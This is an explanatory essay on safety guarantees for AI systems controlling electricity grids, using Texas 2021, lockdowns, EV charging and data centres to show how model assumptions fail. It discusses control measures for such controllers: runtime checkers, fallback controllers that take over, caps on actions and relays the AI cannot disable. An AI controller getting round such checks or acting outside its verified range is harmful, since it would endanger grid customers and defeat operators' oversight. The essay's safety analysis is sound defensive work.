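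This separation is harder when the controller works through people's own devices. Suppose the town has no battery, but 10,000 electric cars charging at 7 kW each make up 70 MW of its load. If one line fails when the load is 140 MW, the AI system has to cut at least 40 MW by pausing the cars. Pausing all of them would cut 70 MW, and if a fifth of the owners override the pause, the remaining 56 MW is still enough. But if half of them override it, perhaps because they want full batteries before a holiday weekend, the load falls by only 35 MW and the remaining line carries 105 MW, which is 5 MW over its limit.

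A record of ordinary days could make the guarantee look stronger than it is, as with power plants in a freeze. A holiday affects all owners at once, so their decisions to override are not independent. Assuming that each owner independently had a 20% chance of overriding would make it seem practically impossible for half of them to do so.

The controller may also change how owners behave. If it often leaves their cars half charged, more of them will override it, and data from before its introduction will no longer describe how they behave. Conformal ranges based on those data would then lose their guarantee.

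Engineers could instead build chargers that owners can't override in an emergency. The verifier would then need to know only that the signal reaches the chargers and how many cars are charging, which meters can measure. But some drivers would find their cars uncharged when they needed them.

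## What could guarantees for AI grid control learn from the grid's record?

Demand models have failed in three ways in recent years, and a supply model failed badly in Texas. Each kind of failure would invalidate a different part of a guarantee for an AI controller. Nobody has run a large grid under such a guarantee, so we infer these lessons from grids that people ran.

### Four ways to void a guarantee

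| What failed | Case | What it would void | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load left the planned range | Texas, 2021 | The set of loads that the proof covers | Forecasts near the edge of the range |
| Load stopped following the weather and the calendar as before | Lockdowns, 2020 | Any load range learned from past data | Errors in the same direction for several days |
| A few customers came to drive the load | Data centres | The assumption that customers' decisions average out | A growing share of load with the same owner, tenant or equipment settings |
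| Plants failed together | Texas, 2021 | Any probability that assumes independent failures | More plants out at once than chance would explain |

On 10 February, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was already forecasting a peak load of about 69,900 MW for 15 February, above the 67,208 MW in its extreme scenario. If an AI controller had had a proof covering loads up to 67,208 MW, its operators could have seen about five days ahead that the proof would stop applying.

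During the lockdowns, the temperature, hour and day of the week were within their usual ranges, so checking these inputs would not have revealed the change in demand. Operators could see it only by comparing forecasts with metered load. A proof that covers a wide, fixed range of loads could still hold after such a change. If load on the imaginary New England-sized grid falls from 12 to 10 GW, a proof for 8 to 20 GW still holds, but the load is outside a statistical range of 0.5 GW either side of the 12 GW forecast.

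Data centres can make demand harder to predict even while total load stays within its range. Planners could track this by squaring each customer's share of the load, summing the squares and taking the inverse. If customers' loads vary independently and by equal percentages, the result is the number of equal-sized customers whose combined load would be just as variable in percentage terms. For a million equal homes, the result is a million. If one data centre takes a tenth of the load and the homes take the rest, it falls to about 100.

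Smaller clusters of outages can be a warning sign of larger ones. On a grid where chance alone would take out about 10 plants, 20 out at once would suggest a shared cause. The outages in the Texas freeze of 2011 were a warning of this kind, ten years before the larger ones in 2021.

### What a stated range is worth

The simplest lesson is to publish a guarantee together with its model and the range of conditions the model covers. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) proposes that an AI system prove its actions will keep variables such as voltage and backup power within bounds "under all possible operating conditions". Dalrymple also writes that the proof would hold only while conditions match the mathematical model, so operators would have to keep checking that they do. For the town with two lines and a battery, the certificate should therefore list its conditions, which are a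 load of 120 to 140 MW, at most one failed line and a charged battery.

The best objection is that ERCOT did publish its range. The figure of 67,208 MW was public in November 2020, but it didn't prepare Texas for what followed. A published range is useful if conditions outside it trigger a specific action, such as starting more plants or returning control to people. Planners also can't make the range too wide, because then no battery setting in the town would pass the check.

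Dalrymple cites nuclear power as an example, where standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure a year. That is a thousand times stricter than a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1 days a year, so confirming it would take about 30,000 years without an outage instead of 30. Nearly all the confidence in such a figure would have to come from the model, so reviewers need to know exactly which conditions the model covers.

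### Limits on size and shared causes

An AI guarantee could limit the size of failures as well as their frequency, while the one-day-in-ten-years standard limits only frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. For example, a grid's curve might allow load shed above 100 MW once in ten years, above 1,000 MW once in 100 years and above 10,000 MW once in 1,000 years. If storms like the one in 2021 cause a shortage every 18 years, Texas would have shortages of the largest size about 55 times as often as this curve allows.

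The largest failures are also the rarest, so planners have the least data on the limit that matters most. Engineers can get around this by capping what a controller can do. If an AI system can switch at most 500 MW at once, its worst single decision does no more harm than the loss of a large power plant, and operators already keep reserves for that. The cap needs no forecast, but a capped controller also couldn't do much about a shortage of 8,000 MW. The cap would have to cover all controllers that might make the same mistake, since the data centres in Virginia dropped about 1,500 MW together even though each site acted alone.

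Shared causes also weaken backups. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². Two devices that each fail once in 1,000 uses would then fail together once in a million. Suppose instead that 5% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both. They now fail together about once in 20,000 uses, or 50 times as often:

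0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

AI controllers could fail together because they share training data. A backup trained on the same mild winters as the main controller would probably make the same mistakes in a severe winter.

Planners can't list causes that nobody has thought of, and the 5% is a guess. But assuming independence means guessing 0%, and the Texas outages show how wrong that can be. Designers can also avoid listing causes by testing a controller on whole recorded storms, with the load, outages and gas shortages as they happened together. PJM's reuse of past outages is similar, and both methods are limited by how few extreme days are on record.

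### When the model stops fitting

An alarm is of little use unless someone has decided what the controller does next. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup controller ready because shutting down isn't always safe. A self-driving car, for example, still needs a driver after its controller shuts down.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of their paper, describes one such design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). An advanced controller runs the system while a checker examines only the next couple of steps. If the system might leave the region from which a simpler controller could recover it, the simpler controller takes over.

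Suppose the town's battery holds 100 MWh, and an AI system uses it to trade electricity. The backup plan requires 50 MWh, enough to run the battery at its full 50 MW for an hour while operators find other power. If the AI system can change the battery's output every five minutes, each step uses at most 4.2 MWh. Before each step, the checker confirms that the battery holds at least 58.3 MWh, enough for two more steps at full output with 50 MWh left over. If it holds less, the backup controller takes over and stops the trading.

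This works however the AI system reached its decisions, and it requires no price forecasts. But the backup plan assumes that an hour is long enough. Operators in Texas shed load for more than 70 hours, and running the battery at full output for 70 hours would take 3,500 MWh.

The choice of alarm matters too. France had three lockdowns, but its electricity use changed strongly only in the first, according to *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*. A controller that switched to special settings whenever the government announced a lockdown would have switched unnecessarily for the other two. An alarm based on forecast errors, like the one López and colleagues propose, would have avoided this, but it can't go off until some forecasts have been wrong.

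### A fallback that needs no forecast

Automatic low-frequency relays act on the frequency alone, whatever caused the shortage, which makes them the grid's best example of a safeguard that doesn't depend on prediction. An AI controller should not be able to disable them.

Still, someone must decide in advance how many customers to connect to the relays, which amounts to forecasting the worst sudden shortage. In ERCOT, the relays cover 25% of peak load, while load shed in February 2021 reached 28%. Rooftop solar can also make a relay counterproductive. If a neighbourhood uses 10 MW and its panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. Relays that respond to frequency don't protect against some dangers, such as high voltage. When data centres in Virginia disconnected in July 2024, frequency rose by less than 0.05 Hz, but operators had to lower the voltage.

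### Who checks the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues think their approach would help regulators, because developers would have to write down their assumptions and others could challenge them. The grid's record supports this. Outsiders can see from New York's published list of modelling changes which assumptions raised or lowered the required margin, but the western utilities' plans didn't contain enough information for anyone to reproduce their forecasts.

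Reviewers may share the planners' blind spots, though, or have a financial interest in the outcome. Review also achieves little if owners can ignore it. Many Texas plant owners didn't follow the voluntary recommendations made after the 2011 freeze. A regulator reviewing an AI controller would need the power to keep it switched off until its developer fixed any problems the review found.

Reviewers could also be asked for specific cases to add to the model, such as the winter of 1989. Developers could then run each case and publish the result, which is harder to ignore than a general warning about extreme weather.

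### A controller that changes the load it predicts

A controller that sends prices or instructions to customers changes the load it predicts, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car whose excellent test record could become misleading if people start driving more aggressively around such cars.

Suppose the town has 10,000 electric cars that each charge at 7 kW for an hour a day. If the owners spread their charging evenly between 5 p.m. and midnight, the cars add about 10 MW to an evening load of 130 MW, for a peak of 140 MW. Now suppose an AI system cuts the price of electricity at midnight, when the rest of the town uses 80 MW. If all the cars start charging at once, they add 70 MW, and the town's peak moves to midnight and rises to 150 MW.

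The next day, a forecast based on that night predicts 150 MW at midnight and about 80 MW at 1 a.m. The AI system moves the low price to 1 a.m., and the cars charge then instead. As a result, the forecast for 1 a.m. is about 70 MW too low, even though the data behind it were accurate. This cycle can repeat every night.

Researchers call such a new peak a rebound peak. In the pilot study *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021), cars that started charging together when the off-peak rate began at midnight created sharper, and sometimes larger, spikes than unmanaged charging. *Electric Vehicle Aggregation Review* (2023) describes rebound peaks in studies from several countries. It also describes a study in which charging could oscillate whether the controls were based on price or load.

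However, most of the simulations may exaggerate the problem. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of cars that respond to prices, almost all of which found a new peak. Of the 38 simulations, 34 assumed that charging would not affect the wholesale price. But if millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, that hour becomes more expensive.

Suppose a country's plants other than wind and solar must supply 30 GW at 2 a.m. and 33 GW at 3 a.m., and its cars need another 9 GWh. If prices are fixed, every car charges at 2 a.m. and the plants must supply 39 GW. But 2 a.m. is then the more expensive hour, so some owners would do better to wait. Owners have no incentive to switch once both hours reach 36 GW, with 6 GWh of charging at 2 a.m. and 3 GWh at 3 a.m.

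Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with cars that buy power when it is cheap and sell it back when it is expensive. He measured the local peak as the average load in the highest 1% of hours, adjusted for the electricity the cars add over the year. The peak rose 260% with fixed prices, but only 5% when prices responded to the charging. If the cars could not sell power back, the peak still more than doubled with fixed prices, but it fell slightly when prices responded.

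Hirth's result is encouraging, but it depends on assumptions about the market and on cars being spread evenly across the country. In a variant where only a quarter of neighbourhoods had the cars, the local peak rose by about three quarters even with responsive prices, because a national price doesn't change when a transformer on one street is overloaded. The simulation also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how customers will respond, and Hirth reports anecdotal evidence that they don't yet. Five of the six field studies in his review found new peaks, though one found them under only one type of tariff. These studies were done in real markets, but with too few cars to move the wholesale price much.

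An AI guarantee therefore has to account for how customers respond to the controller's own signal. The town's verifier could allow for every possible response, from none of the cars that receive the signal charging to all of them charging. If one line fails at midnight, the other can carry 100 MW, which leaves 20 MW for charging. Each car draws 7 kW, so the AI system could offer the low price to at most 2,857 cars at a time, and charging all 10,000 would take four groups and at least four hours. This assumes that the other cars wait their turn.

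### A proof covers every case in its set

The midnight check also shows how a worst-case proof differs from an LOLE. The proof covers every response that its designers included, however unlikely. An LOLE is an average over simulated cases, so one rare disaster hardly changes the average.

On the grid with six 100 MW units and a 350 MW load, one can prove that customers keep their power if any two units fail, whether by chance or because of the same cold spell. The LOLE, by contrast, rose nearly sixfold once the calculation included one bitterly cold day.

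But the proof doesn't cover a third failure. The chance of three or more failures is 0.2% on an ordinary hot day and 26% on the bitterly cold day. An operator would therefore want both a proof for the cases in the set and an estimate, accounting for shared causes, of how often conditions will fall outside it.

### Can anyone prove things about the physical and social world?

Ammann's essay responds partly to a critique by Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, he says, engineers verified the software on NASA's Perseverance lander, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. He also doubts that anyone can measure the starting state of a complex system in enough detail.

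Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about models, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself or having complete measurements. Such a model allows for every outcome that could really happen, plus some that couldn't. In a comment on Dickson's critique, Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the approach can work with a stated probability of harm and doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

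Zac Hatfield-Dodds is also sceptical. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that some proposals would need models of biology far beyond the current science, though he broadly supports using AI to write verified software. He also appears to have written a comment under Ammann's essay that dismisses the idea that such cautious models could be tight enough to be useful. The comment calls monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless if people really had a guarantee. That criticism is fair if "guarantee" means certainty, but operators need monitoring to know whether a guarantee that depends on a model still applies.

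Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for the approach, but not problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. Total household demand is usually predictable in this way. But a lockdown, a severe freeze or a price cut at midnight changes demand in millions of households at once, and a few data centres are too large for their demand to average out. The approach therefore suits grid demand on most days, but fits poorly on some of the days when a guarantee matters most.

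Texas also shows why a cautious model may not be useful. ERCOT had 82,513 MW of resources. With 34,000 MW of plants unavailable, it would have had about 48,500 MW left to serve a load of 76,819 MW. A verifier with an accurate model would have rejected every plan that kept all customers connected. It could still have helped with a more modest specification, such as preventing the grid from collapsing and keeping each household's outages to a few hours at a time.

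### Would better prediction have saved Texas?

Texas arguably had a problem with equipment more than with prediction. By 14 February, ERCOT's forecast of the next day's peak was almost exact, but operators still had to shed up to 20,000 MW of load. An AI controller with perfect foresight might have rotated the outages better and kept power on at gas facilities, but it couldn't have run frozen plants.

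Winter protection would probably have done much more. ERCOT lost 27,567 MW to weather in the worst hour, and the 67% reduction that FERC and NERC estimated would have saved about 18,500 MW of that. The gain in supply would have been smaller, because ERCOT's figure counts iced wind farms at full capacity.

Better forecasts years earlier could have helped, though. ERCOT's worst-case scenario underestimated outages by about 20,000 MW, roughly twice its error on load. To judge whether insulation was worth the money, owners also had to guess how often severe cold would return. The commenter who warned NERC that the next such winter might be 30 years away was making that kind of forecast.
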